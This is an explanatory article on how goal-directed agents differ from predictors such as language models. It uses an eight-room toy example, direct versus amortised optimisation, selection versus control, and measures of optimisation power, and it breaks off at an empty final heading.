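# Agency as steering the world over long horizons, and how it differs from prediction in language models

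## Predictors, policies and planners

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to bring about some result, and a predictor is a system that estimates what comes next. A chess program trying to win is an agent, and a weather model is a predictor. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to classify. Their developers first train them to predict text. People then use them to write software, to operate websites and, as Zhu notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), to control robots in recent experiments. When such a system produces text or actions that look purposeful, it may be pursuing a result, or it may be continuing a pattern from the records of people who pursued results.

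People use the word "agent" loosely. Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, introduces language models as "computational agents" that converse with people, and then describes them as assigning probabilities to sequences of words. A stricter definition is based on a system's effects. A *world state* is a full description, at one moment, of the part of the world under discussion. A system *steers* if it acts so that the world ends in a small set of states from many different starting points. An agent in the stricter sense steers over many steps and corrects for disturbances on the way. This definition doesn't specify how the system chooses its actions.

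### Predicting text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Developers train such a model by *next-token prediction*. They feed in a very large body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that came next. A language model with only this training is a *base model*.

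The model outputs a list of probabilities, and a further step has to turn the list into text. This step is usually *sampling*, in which a program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A program could instead take the most probable token every time, which would produce different behaviour from the same probabilities.

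*Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to specify which outcome occurred, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. A *posterior* is the set of probabilities one should hold after seeing the evidence. One computes it by multiplying each earlier probability by how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescaling so the results sum to 1.

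### Choosing actions

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. In Zhu's notation it is π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. A language model has this form if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Having a policy is therefore not evidence of having an aim, because any rule from situations to actions counts, including one for moving at random.

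*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial. The policy acts, a numerical reward comes back, and the learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the expected total. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise as

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where s₀ is the starting state, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models, scoring a whole answer or course of action by its result.

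The *horizon* is the number of steps between an action and its intended result. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) uses the term for the number of time steps that a planner plans for. Many methods limit the horizon gradually, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

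A *planner* uses a model of the world to compare possible courses of action before acting. The simplest method is forward search. The program starts from the current state and lists every action, every state that could follow, every action from those states, and so on to some depth d. It adds up the rewards along each path and returns the first action on the best one. The running time grows as (number of states × number of actions)^d, so practical planners prune or sample the tree. Many also carry out only the first action, observe what happened and plan again.

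That last habit is an instance of *feedback*, observing the result of earlier actions before choosing the next. Murphy shows its value with a two-move example. Going down first gives a certain reward of 20. Going up first leads with equal chance to one of two states, and the second move then gives a reward of 30 if it suits the state and nothing if it does not. If a planner must commit to both moves in advance, going up has an expected reward of only 15, so the planner goes down and gets 20. If it can observe the state before its second move, it goes up and gets 30 every time.

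*Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares policies and planners. A policy takes in a state and returns probabilities of actions. A planner takes in the environment and an objective, and returns a policy. The finished policy may reflect the environment and objective only in its action probabilities.

### Eight rooms in a ring

We can measure these differences in a small example. Eight rooms, numbered 0 to 7, form a ring, and a token is equally likely to start in any of them, so the entropy of its starting position is 3 bits. A move shifts the token clockwise by 0 to 7 rooms. In records of many people making one move each, 70% moved the token to room 3 and 30% to room 6, whichever room it started in.

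A planner has the map of the ring and the goal of reaching room 3. When the counter is in room 5, the planner computes where each of the eight possible shifts would lead, finds that a shift of 6 leads to room 3, and makes that move. It uses the same procedure from any other room, so the counter always ends in room 3 and the entropy of its final position is zero.

Now take a perfect predictor of the records, one whose probabilities equal the frequencies in them. For a counter in room 5 it gives 70% to a shift of 6 and 30% to a shift of 1. If a program samples from these probabilities and carries out the samples as moves, the counter ends in room 3 in 70% of cases and in room 6 in 30%, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. That is far below the 3 bits at the start, so the sampled predictor does steer to some extent. Its steering is a copy of what the people did. A predictor that put 100% on room 3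 would be more useful to somebody who wanted to get there, but it would be a worse description of the records. (Taking the most probable move every time, in place of sampling, would also bring the counter to room 3 without fail. The steering depends on that extra step as well as on the predictor.)

In robotics, behaviour cloning trains a policy to give high probability to the actions in human demonstrations. Zhu points out that a policy trained on data from several demonstrators may likewise reflect a mixture of their behaviours. The Alignment Forum post *Agents vs predictors* describes a predictor more generally as aggregating over a distribution of agents, with any particular agent being one sample from that distribution.

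A predictor's behaviour over many steps depends on the people it is predicting, and it can look very single-minded if they are. Suppose that the 70/30 split arises because 70% of people always go to room 3 and the rest always go to room 6. If a predictor has learned this regularity from longer records and has the person's earlier trips in its input, one trip to room 3 is enough for it to assign 100% probability to room 3 for that person. From then on, its sampled moves are the same as the planner's. If instead each person varies from trip to trip, the predictor stays at 70/30, and the chance of ten trips in a row to room 3 is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Records with only one trip per person can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

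The remaining system is a policy trained on the planner's solutions. Run the planner from every room, write down its answers and fit a policy to them. The result is in effect a table of eight entries: for starts 0 to 7, shift by 3, 2, 1, 0, 7, 6, 5, 4. A real counterpart is the network inside AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game, and its training pushes a neural network's move probabilities towards the ones that the search arrived at, as Murphy explains. (The network in turn guides later searches, so AlphaZero as a whole is a mixture of policy and planner.)

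In the ring, the trained policy and the planner make the same move from every room, so they recover equally well from disturbances. If somebody pushes the counter from room 3 into room 7, the planner computes a shift of 4, and the policy looks up the same shift in its table. Correcting for disturbances is part of what makes a system an agent in the strict sense, and the policy does it with almost no computation.

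### When the goal or the map changes

The trained policy and the planner behave differently when something the table left out changes. Suppose somebody now wants the counter in room 6 and gives the planner this new goal. Or suppose the goal is still room 3, but moves now shift the counter anticlockwise and the planner receives the corrected map. The entries below are the share of trips that end in the goal room.

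| Situation | Planner | Sampled predictor | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is room 3, original map | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Goal is now room 6 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Goal is room 3, moves reversed | 100% | 17.5% | 25% |

With the new goal, the trained policy still moves the counter to room 3. If the moves are reversed instead, a counter that starts in room s ends in room 2s − 3 (counting round the ring). Its final position is then spread evenly over rooms 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the entropy of that position rises from zero to 2 bits.

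A planner that still has the old map makes the same wrong moves as the table, so a failure after a change shows an absence of planning only if the system received information about the change. A policy can also take the goal as an input. Murphy calls this a universal policy, and in the ring it would be a table of 64 entries, one for each pair of start and goal. This table passes the test with room 6 but still fails when the moves reverse. A larger table could cover reversed moves too, and so on, so success after a change is good evidence of planning only when training did not already cover that kind of change.

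*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese moves mostly to the left, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials, it starts going left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water very efficiently, but it is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

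Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it does not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers does qualify, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. They treat learned policies in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. Judged by steering, the thermostat and the finished policy both qualify, at least while conditions stay normal. This disagreement is partly about words, but the substantive question is whether a system can respond to new consequences of its actions without being rebuilt or retrained. The answer is not obvious for language models. Their parameters stay fixed in use, but their input can include a long history, and Zhu observes that past transitions can help a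 policy identify how its environment behaves.

### Two questions about any system

The eight rooms separate two questions. The first is whether a system is for changing the world or predicting it. In practice, this depends on whether it keeps reaching the same destination or keeps matching the records when circumstances change. The second is whether it computes its output by a fresh search for each case or by a mapping learned in advance, a distinction that *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* takes from Bayesian statistics.

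Whether a system searches is independent of whether it pursues results. The planner and the trained policy both serve to bring the counter to room 3, but only the planner searches. A predictor could use a stored list of probabilities, but it could also search: for each start, it could compute which move leads to room 3 and which to room 6, then assign them 70% and 30%. The two predictors would be indistinguishable on the original records. So evidence that a language model searches does not establish that it pursues results, or the reverse.

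To test for purpose, one can change the goal or the environment, as in the ring, or tell the system what others do. *Agents vs predictors* proposes the second approach. A predictor told that most people now go to room 6 should change its probabilities, while a planner whose goal is room 3 has no reason to change course. The test gives a clearer result in the ring than elsewhere. What other helpful systems do is some evidence about what is helpful, so an agent that tries to be helpful would shift a little too. The post therefore recommends using the test to compare models with each other.

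To test whether a system searches or applies a stored mapping, researchers can set problems unlike those in training and vary the computing time. A search can use extra time to compare more candidates, unlike a single pass through a stored mapping. Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity for a map of the environment or signs of actions it has yet to take. This internal evidence is needed partly because behaviour alone identifies a goal only under strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists them: the observer sees everything relevant, the system maximises its objective optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments at will. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

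Task length matters mainly for steering. A system that averages one uncorrected error per hundred steps completes a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time. A policy that imitates demonstrations can do worse, because each error may lead to situations that the demonstrators seldom met. Reliable success over many steps therefore requires either a very low error rate or a way to notice and repair errors.

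## Direct and amortised optimisation

In the ring of eight rooms, the planner and the trained policy make the same moves by different procedures. The planner uses *direct optimisation*, which computes an answer for the case at hand by comparing candidates against an objective. The trained policy uses *amortised optimisation*, which applies a previously learned mapping from cases to answers and so needs little computation for each new case. In accounting, to amortise a cost is to spread it over a period. Here, the computation used to learn the mapping is spread over all its later uses.

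### From statistics to AI safety

*Amortised inference* is the reuse of earlier inferences to answer related questions. The term comes from the problem of computing posteriors. In a model with many interacting variables, exact calculation often takes too long, so a program has to approximate. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, observed that almost all widely used algorithms for this are memoryless, meaning that they work out each answer from scratch even when a question is repeated. People seem to reuse what they have already worked out. Gershman and Goodman give the example of a picture that most viewers find very hard to make out until they recognise a dalmatian in it. From then on, they see the dog at once.

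Gershman and Goodman tested for such reuse with a puzzle about military officers whom an enemy is trying to bribe. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if the immediate superior defects, and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. Half of the 146 participants answered a question about a middle-ranking officer, then a harder question about the general that builds on the first answer. The other half answered the harder question first. When the easier question came first, people's answers to it helped predict their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). There was no significant correlation in the opposite order. In a second, timed experiment, people also answered the harder question relatively faster if the easier one had come first. The effect is modest, and many different algorithms would fit the data, as Gershman and Goodman acknowledge.

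In machine learning, amortised inference became prominent with the variational autoencoder, according to Beren Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021). A variational autoencoder learns to describe images, or other data, by a few hidden numbers from which it can rebuild them. For each image, it has to infer which hidden numbers probably produced it. Older methods run a separate optimisation for every image, while the autoencoder uses a network to output an answer in one pass. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) timed both approaches on a batch of 1,024 such problems. The network took 0.4 milliseconds, and solving the problems from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amos gives the speed-up as 25,000 times (the rounded times give 20,000). Millidge's thesis adds that amortised estimates are generally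 worse than those that optimising each case separately can reach.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, classified methods for choosing actions in the same way. Most planning algorithms optimise afresh in each state, while most learned policies are amortised. They also distinguished policies, which give one action at a time, from plans, which are sequences of actions, and found no established algorithm that learns to map a state to a whole plan. The closest example they gave was the fixed action patterns of animals.

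Millidge then brought the distinction into AI safety with *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post for the AI safety company Conjecture. Much of the earlier writing on the dangers of advanced AI had imagined a direct optimiser of unlimited power. Millidge argued that most of modern machine learning, including language models, is amortised, and that this changes what we should expect from it.

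### The procedures in symbols

Let x be a case, y a candidate answer, and L(x, y) a number saying how bad y is as an answer to x. Direct optimisation returns

y*(x) = argmin_y L(x, y)

where argmin_y stands for the y that makes L smallest. Amortised optimisation starts from a dataset of solved cases (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a function f with adjustable parameters φ. It chooses

φ̂ = argmin_φ of the average of D(yᵢ, f_φ(xᵢ))

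where D measures how far the function's answer is from the stored one. For a new case x it outputs f_φ̂(x). This procedure also minimises something, but it does so over φ, and before the new case arrives.

The formulas in Millidge's post are harder to follow. A commenter complained that θ stands for an answer in some places and for the fitted parameters in another, and that the direct formula compares a distribution over θ with a joint distribution over θ and x. The second problem doesn't change which θ comes out best, because for a fixed x the joint distribution differs from the posterior only by a constant factor. The formulas above largely follow the commenter's own version, which also covers problems outside statistics.

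For example, the square root of x is the positive y that minimises L(x, y) = (y² − x)². A direct method can start from any positive guess and correct it. If y is too large, then x/y is too small, so the average of the two is a better guess. For x = 100 and a first guess of 34, the next guesses are 18.5, 11.9, 10.2 and 10.0. An amortised method might take two solved cases, √1 = 1 and √4 = 2, and fit a straight line through them, f(x) = (x + 2)/3. For x = 2, the line gives 1.33, close to the true 1.41, using one addition and one division. For x = 100, it gives 34, although the true root is 10.

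Amos describes two ways to fit f. *Regression* fits f to stored solutions, as with the line. *Objective-based* learning adjusts φ so that L(x, f_φ(x)) is small on average over the training cases, and it needs no stored solutions. Regression works poorly when a case has several good answers. Suppose the counter in the ring could move both ways. It could then reach room 3 from room 7 by a shift of +4 or −4. A function fitted to both shifts by squared error outputs their average, zero, which leaves the counter in room 7. Objective-based learning can settle on either shift.

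### What Millidge infers

Millidge first compares the two procedures under unlimited computing power, where a direct optimiser finds the best answer to the problem and an amortised optimiser finds the exact posterior over solutions given its data. Extra computing power therefore makes the amortised optimiser a better model of the data. Likewise, in the ring, the planner always reaches room 3, while the perfect predictor stays at 70/30 however much computing power it has.

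This is true of a function fitted to a fixed set of records but not of amortisation in general, because what an amortised system converges to depends on what its training rewards. A flexible enough function trained by objective-based learning with unlimited computing would minimise L on every case that training covers, just as direct optimisation would. The formulas of Millidge and colleagues already imply this, since their amortised objective is the direct one averaged over a dataset.

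Direct and amortised optimisation also differ in how much data they need. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas Millidge says an amortised player would have to see millions of games. Chess suits search because its rules are short and exact. Millidge concedes in the post that direct optimisation does much worse where there are very many possible actions, random events or hidden information. In the comments, Millidge adds that small errors in a model of the world grow quickly over a long plan, which is why working controllers rely on feedback.

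Direct and amortised optimisers also behave differently in unfamiliar situations. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can act in ways completely unlike its earlier behaviour. An amortised system depends on how its function generalises, and Millidge doubts that current neural networks generalise accurately far from their training data. Millidge finds this hopeful, because amortised systems should then stay close to their past behaviour and are unlikely to gain abilities suddenly from little data. Developers can also shape them through the dataset as well as the reward. This conclusion assumes that the data give unsafe outcomes a low probability, in which case the main remaining danger is misgeneralisation.

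That danger may be larger than the post suggests. The fitted line follows the same rule at x = 100 as it did between 1 and 4, but its value there is more than three times too big. A system can likewise continue an old pattern where the pattern does harm. Millidge also expects developers to be able to use *scaling laws* to characterise behaviour outside the training range before deployment. These laws describe how predictions improve regularly as models and datasets grow. A commenter doubted this would work, because the laws describe performance on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the other kinds of data a system might meet.

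### A textbook from 2100

Millidge argues that, even in theory, people can't get a solution to AI safety by asking a future version of OpenAI's GPT for a textbook from the year 2100 that sets it out, as some had hoped. Training moves the model towards the posterior over text given its dataset, which at the time was the internet as of 2022. That dataset contains no books from 2100, but it does contain speculation about what such a book might say. A perfect predictor would therefore write the sort of speculation that people write today, right or wrong. Making a model better at prediction would bring its answer closer to that speculation, but not to the solution.

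The rule for posteriors shows why. A page headed "2100" might come from a real author of that year or from a present-day author imagining one. The real future author starts at probability zero, and the rule only multiplies that number, so no evidence can raise it. An imperfect model might misjudge this and write as if the future author were real. Millidge allows that an intermediate model could work out the solution while still making this mistake, but expects the mistake to become rarer as models improve.

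This argument holds for predicting that dataset. It concerns only which text the model would produce, and leaves open what the model could work out if something else required it. It also depends on the records containing no real instance of the thing requested. Records of arithmetic do contain many correct sums, so a very good predictor must also get new sums right, including ones that nobody has written down. The argument doesn't cover a model that developers go on to train on outcomes, because that training rewards results, not only resemblance to the records.

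### Four kinds of system

What a system is for and how it computes its output are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | Direct: a search for each case | Amortised: a mapping learned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A planner, such as a chess program that searches through moves | A trained policy, such as one fitted to a planner's moves |
| Predicting | Case-by-case computation of a posterior | A language model's single pass from text to next-token probabilities |

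People who contrast "an agent" with "a language model" usually have in mind the planner and the single pass, which differ in both purpose and procedure. If a planner breaks with human precedent and a base model follows it, the reason could be that the model was trained to match human records, that it doesn't search, or both. To separate these explanations, one has to change one thing at a time, for instance by comparing the planner with a policy trained on its moves, or the language model with a program that computes a posterior afresh from the same text.

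Some of Millidge's claims follow from amortisation and others from prediction. Amortisation explains the small amount of compute needed per case and the dependence on generalisation. The textbook argument comes from prediction, because an ideal statistician who had all the text of 2022, and who searched long enough to find the exact posterior for this one request, would also conclude that a present-day author was speculating. The need for data comes from both. A predictor of how people play chess needs records of people playing, however much it searches, because the rules don't determine which mistakes people make.

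### Programs that do both

Strong game-playing programs combine direct and amortised optimisation. The standard example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. A Go board has 361 points, so the first three moves alone allow 361 × 360 × 359 sequences, about 47 million, and no program can follow them all to the end of a game. AlphaGo's policy network therefore gives each move a probability, and the tree search concentrates on the probable ones. If that left five serious candidates at each turn, three moves would give 125 sequences. A value network estimates each side's chance of winning from a position, which reduces the need to play every line out to the end. The tree search works out what follows from particular moves in the current position and compares the results. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* classes AlphaGo as direct at its core,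 with heavy use of amortisation to make the search feasible.

Amos calls a model *semi-amortised* if it can use the objective while solving a case, typically over several rounds. The square-root example becomes semi-amortised if the line supplies the first guess and the averaging rule improves it. For x = 2, one correction changes the guess from 1.333 to 1.417, close to the true value of 1.414. Designers can train the first guess separately, or they can train the whole process end to end so that the model learns a starting point from which the corrections work well. In variational inference, end-to-end training has given better results.

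Millidge thinks that advanced AI will probably be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortisation, partly because people seem to combine habit and planning in that way, but describes this view as highly uncertain.

### Objections in the comments

Several readers of the post thought the distinction mattered less than Millidge claimed. One objected that everything can count as modelling a distribution. A developer could train a model to imitate a superintelligent system's recorded decisions, and the result would be amortised and as dangerous as the original. Another reader replied that the distinction does exclude the textbook from 2100. The two points are compatible. Calling a system a model of a distribution is uninformative unless one says which distribution. A model of the ring's records and a model of the planner's moves are both amortised, but only the second always reaches room 3.

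A network that learned a mapping might also search internally. A language model computes each set of probabilities in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Millidge thinks this makes powerful internal search difficult, because search usually needs repetition and branching. A commenter replied that the range of possible networks is very large, and that nobody knows what a direct optimiser requires.

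A single pass can contain a short search, but not one that continues until the problem is solved. For example, we can write out three rounds of the averaging rule for square roots as a fixed sequence of operations with no loop. Applied to the fitted line's answer for x = 100, these operations change it from 34 to 10.2. For x = 1,000,000, they only reduce the line's answer from 333,334 to about 41,675, when the right answer is 1,000. Training could find such a procedure without anybody intending it. A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of the post from 2023, imagines a crude learner that can choose only between a search algorithm and something random, and that will adopt the search algorithm if it fits the data better.

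A language model can also search over many passes, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Millidge regards written step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation. Programmers can put a model inside a larger program that generates and compares plans. One network can therefore be both amortised, which describes how it acquired its mapping, and direct, which describes how it handles a case.

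The most practically important objection is that Millidge's account of unlimited computing takes the dataset as fixed. A commenter pointed out that in reinforcement learning, developers would spend extra computing mainly on generating more experience. If that experience includes the solutions a direct optimiser would have found, the amortised system learns them too, and removing the unwanted ones from the data could be as hard as keeping a search from finding them. AlphaZero, for example, learns from the results of its own searches. It needs a great many games, but it can generate them from the rules, so staying close to its data does not mean playing like people.

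Developers face a similar choice with language models. They can train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers roughly as human judges would. They can then generate many answers to a question and return the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation, or use reinforcement learning to make the language model give high-scoring answers at the first attempt, which is amortised optimisation. If one answer in ten is correct and the reward model always scores correct answers highest, the best of 20 answers is correct 88% of the time, but this takes 20 times as much compute as generating one. If developers then train the language model on the highest-scoring answers, it can achieve some of that improvement while generating only one answer. However, it may learn the results of the search without learning how to search, so it can still fail where a new search would succeed, as the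 trained policy in the ring does when the moves reverse.

Training can also remove a system's need to predict consequences. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, a post from April 2023, notes that a planner must estimate what its actions will lead to, whereas evolution and machine-learning training can select on what did happen. An animal that avoids stubbing its toes because it hurts doesn't need to calculate how stubbing them would affect its chances of reproducing. *Optimisation*, a 2026 post about selective and predictive processes, warns that an observer who finds little computation in a system may underestimate how thoroughly an earlier process optimised its behaviour.

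Direct and amortised optimisation may be two ends of a range, which is how *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* presents them. A commenter there remarked that a language model set to always give its most probable token is also picking a maximum. This is true in a limited sense, because the program compares every token in the vocabulary, but only by predicted probability and only one token ahead. A game-playing agent that picks the action with the highest learned value is a similar case, and *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* suggests treating it as optimising its own learned estimate, which may differ from the reward. It is useful to establish how many candidates a system in the middle of the range compares, and by what measure.

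### Selection and control

Abram Demski had drawn a related distinction in 2019, in *Selection vs Control*. A *selection* process can try and score many candidates, and only the final output matters. Algorithms that search for good neural network settings work this way. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world, and each choice changes what it can do afterwards.

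Direct optimisation is close to selection, but control is not the same as amortisation. A controller is anything that acts well over the course of events, whatever goes on inside it, so the planner and the trained policy are both controllers. A chess program is a controller during a match and runs a selection process when it weighs its moves. Selection can also come earlier, as when engineers train a robot's policy in a simulation. Demski considers search inside a controller the best way known to build very powerful controllers, but thinks that systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage. Plants and thermostats correct for disturbances without comparing options. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formulas that an engineer derived, although Demski isn't sure that real ones do. Such a missile would not fit any of the four kinds in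 the table, because it neither searches in flight nor applies a mapping learned from data.

Demski tries several ways to make the distinction exact and is not satisfied with any of them. The best candidate is the difference between offline algorithms, where only the end result counts, and online algorithms, where every outcome counts. Natural selection is a counterexample because it is clearly selection but looks more like an online process.

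Demski insists that selection and control should be judged differently. The search inside a planner is good if it finds the best option according to the planner's model, while the planner as a whole is good if the world turns out as intended. If the planner's map of the ring is outdated, the search can work perfectly and still leave the counter in the wrong room. An observer can also compare a selection process's output with a candidate drawn at random from the same set. A controller takes only one path, so to measure how much it achieved, the observer has to specify what would have happened without it.

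## Measuring how far a system steers the world

An observer can judge how much a controller achieved by comparing the result with what chance would have produced. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this comparison to define *optimisation power* in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

### Hitting a small target

The definition needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can simply count them. The optimisation power of an outcome x is

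OP(x) = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as x)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. The share of outcomes at least this good is 2/8, which gives a score of 2 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target gives about 20 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others by default, the measure replaces the share with the probability of doing at least this well without any optimisation, so a score of 2 bits means that this probability was one in four.

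Suppose someone wants the counter in room 3 of the ring and considers the other seven rooms equally bad. The planner scores 3 bits, and ending in any other room scores zero. The sampled predictor reaches room 3 in 70% of cases, so it averages 2.1 bits. If the person also prefers a near miss to a distant one, room 6 is slightly better than the worst result, and reaching it scores 0.19 bits. The predictor's average then rises to 2.16 bits, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

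An observer who chooses the preferences after seeing the outcome can find great power in anything. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so the observer could credit a mind that wanted exactly that sequence with 30 bits of power. Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to state the preference. Attributing a goal to something is worthwhile only if it shortens the whole description of events, including the description of the goal. Specifying one sequence of 30 flips takes 30 bits and saves 30, so there is no gain. Specifying a room in the ring takes 3 bits and saves 30 if the counter then goes there on ten trips.

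A simpler description may still work as well as one that mentions a goal. Yudkowsky notes that if a coin always lands heads, we can say just that, without adding that the coin wants to. Describing a system by its goal becomes more useful when disturbances make its individual steps hard to predict but leave its final result easy to predict.

Optimisation power also doesn't measure effort. The planner compares eight shifts and the trained policy looks up one, yet both score 3 bits for reaching room 3. A commenter objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials. Yudkowsky treats effort as a separate quantity that depends on whose effort is counted. For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, but the machine had to search again in every game.

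### Recovering from disturbances

A lucky outcome can also have a high optimisation power. Alex Flint's 2020 definition avoids this problem because it is based on how a system behaves over time. An *optimising system* tends to evolve towards a small *target set* of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint applies the definition to whole physical systems, such as a building site together with its workers, materials and plans. If somebody removes a wall during the night, the workers replace it and still finish the house.

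Flint also gives the example of a program that finds √2 by repeatedly correcting a guess. The averaging rule for square roots works the same way. If somebody overwrites the current guess with 34, seven rounds of averaging bring it back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The straight line fitted to √1 and √4 gives its answer in one step, so it has no running guess to disturb.

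One reader thought the definition wrongly excluded one-step methods, such as solving an optimisation problem by algebra. Flint does class a neural network that recognises faces in a single pass as an AI system but not an optimising system. A language model's single pass would fall outside the definition for the same reason. A larger system containing the model, a program that carries out its actions and the surroundings it observes could still qualify.

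Flint compares optimising systems in three respects. *Robustness* is the range of disturbances a system can absorb. *Duality* is how far we can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny physical change could give the system a different target. A robot that moves a vase is easy to separate from the vase, and changing a few memory cells can give it a new destination. A tree can regrow after its trunk is cut through, so it is more robust than any comparable machine, but it has no separate part that does the optimising. Changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells.

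Some goals have no fixed set of target states. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, for example, would always prefer to go faster. A ranking of states describes such goals better than a division into targets and non-targets.

### Goals as codes

In 2021, John Wentworth connected the idea of a small target with the standard theory of rational choice. In that theory, a *utility function* u gives each world state a number, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Wentworth showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to encode the world under a suitable model.

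An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable states. If a model gives state x the probability m(x), the best code for that model uses −log₂ m(x) bits to describe x. A *goal model* gives high probability to the states that an agent wants, whether or not they are likely to occur. A builder's goal model has a short code for a finished house and a long one for a pile of timber, so building the house shortens the description of the world under that model.

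To turn a utility function into a goal model, let

m(x) = 2^(u(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^(u(x)) over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives −log₂ m(x) = log₂ Z − u(x). If an action leads to state x with probability p(x), the average code length is

Σ p(x) · (−log₂ m(x)) = log₂ Z − Σ p(x) · u(x)

The term log₂ Z is the same for every action, so the action with the shortest average code also has the highest expected utility. Conversely, any goal model m without zero probabilities gives a utility function u(x) = log₂ m(x). If utility has no upper limit, Z can be infinite. Wentworth therefore compares code lengths, because the differences between them can stay finite.

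The average code length has two parts. Because log₂(1/m) = log₂(1/p) + log₂(p/m), we can write

Σ p log₂(1/m) = Σ p log₂(1/p) + Σ p log₂(p/m)

The right-hand side is the entropy of p plus the *KL divergence* of p from m, which is the number of extra bits needed to describe p with a code built for m. Neither term can be negative. An agent can therefore shorten the code by making the world more predictable, by making it more like the goal model, or both.

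For the ring, we use a goal model that gives room 3 a probability of 0.93 and each of the other seven rooms 0.01. This corresponds to a utility of 6.54 in room 3 and zero elsewhere. The code uses 0.10 bits for room 3 and 6.64 bits for any other room. The last column below gives the average optimisation power when the other seven rooms are equally bad.

| Where the counter ends | Entropy | KL divergence | Total code length | Average optimisation power |
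|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any room with equal chance (untouched) | 3 | 2.83 | 5.83 | 0.375 |
| Room 3 in 70% of cases, room 6 in 30% (sampled predictor) | 0.88 | 1.19 | 2.07 | 2.1 |
| Always room 3 (planner) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Always room 6 | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |

A system that always ends in room 6 is perfectly predictable, but it does worse than leaving the counter alone. Low entropy by itself does not identify a goal. If the goal model favoured room 6 instead, this system's outcome would take 0.10 bits to encode and the planner's would take 6.64.

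The observer therefore needs independent evidence about the goal. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) explains that one can invent a utility function to fit almost any behaviour. A rock, for example, could be described as maximising a utility function that is highest when the rock stays where it is.

The same code-length formula applies to prediction, but a predictor and an agent change different parts of it. A predictor adjusts its model m while the world's distribution p stays fixed, and its average code is shortest when m equals p. An agent instead changes the world to fit a fixed goal model. If it can choose any distribution, it does best by putting all the probability on the state that the goal model favours most.

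Suppose that the goal model gives 70% to room 3 and 30% to room 6. A world that matches this model costs 0.88 bits, but a counter that is always in room 3 costs only 0.51. Matching the goal model is the best choice only if the agent cannot reduce the entropy. (Active inference, a theory that treats choosing actions as a form of inference, uses closely related quantities.)

### The problem of scale

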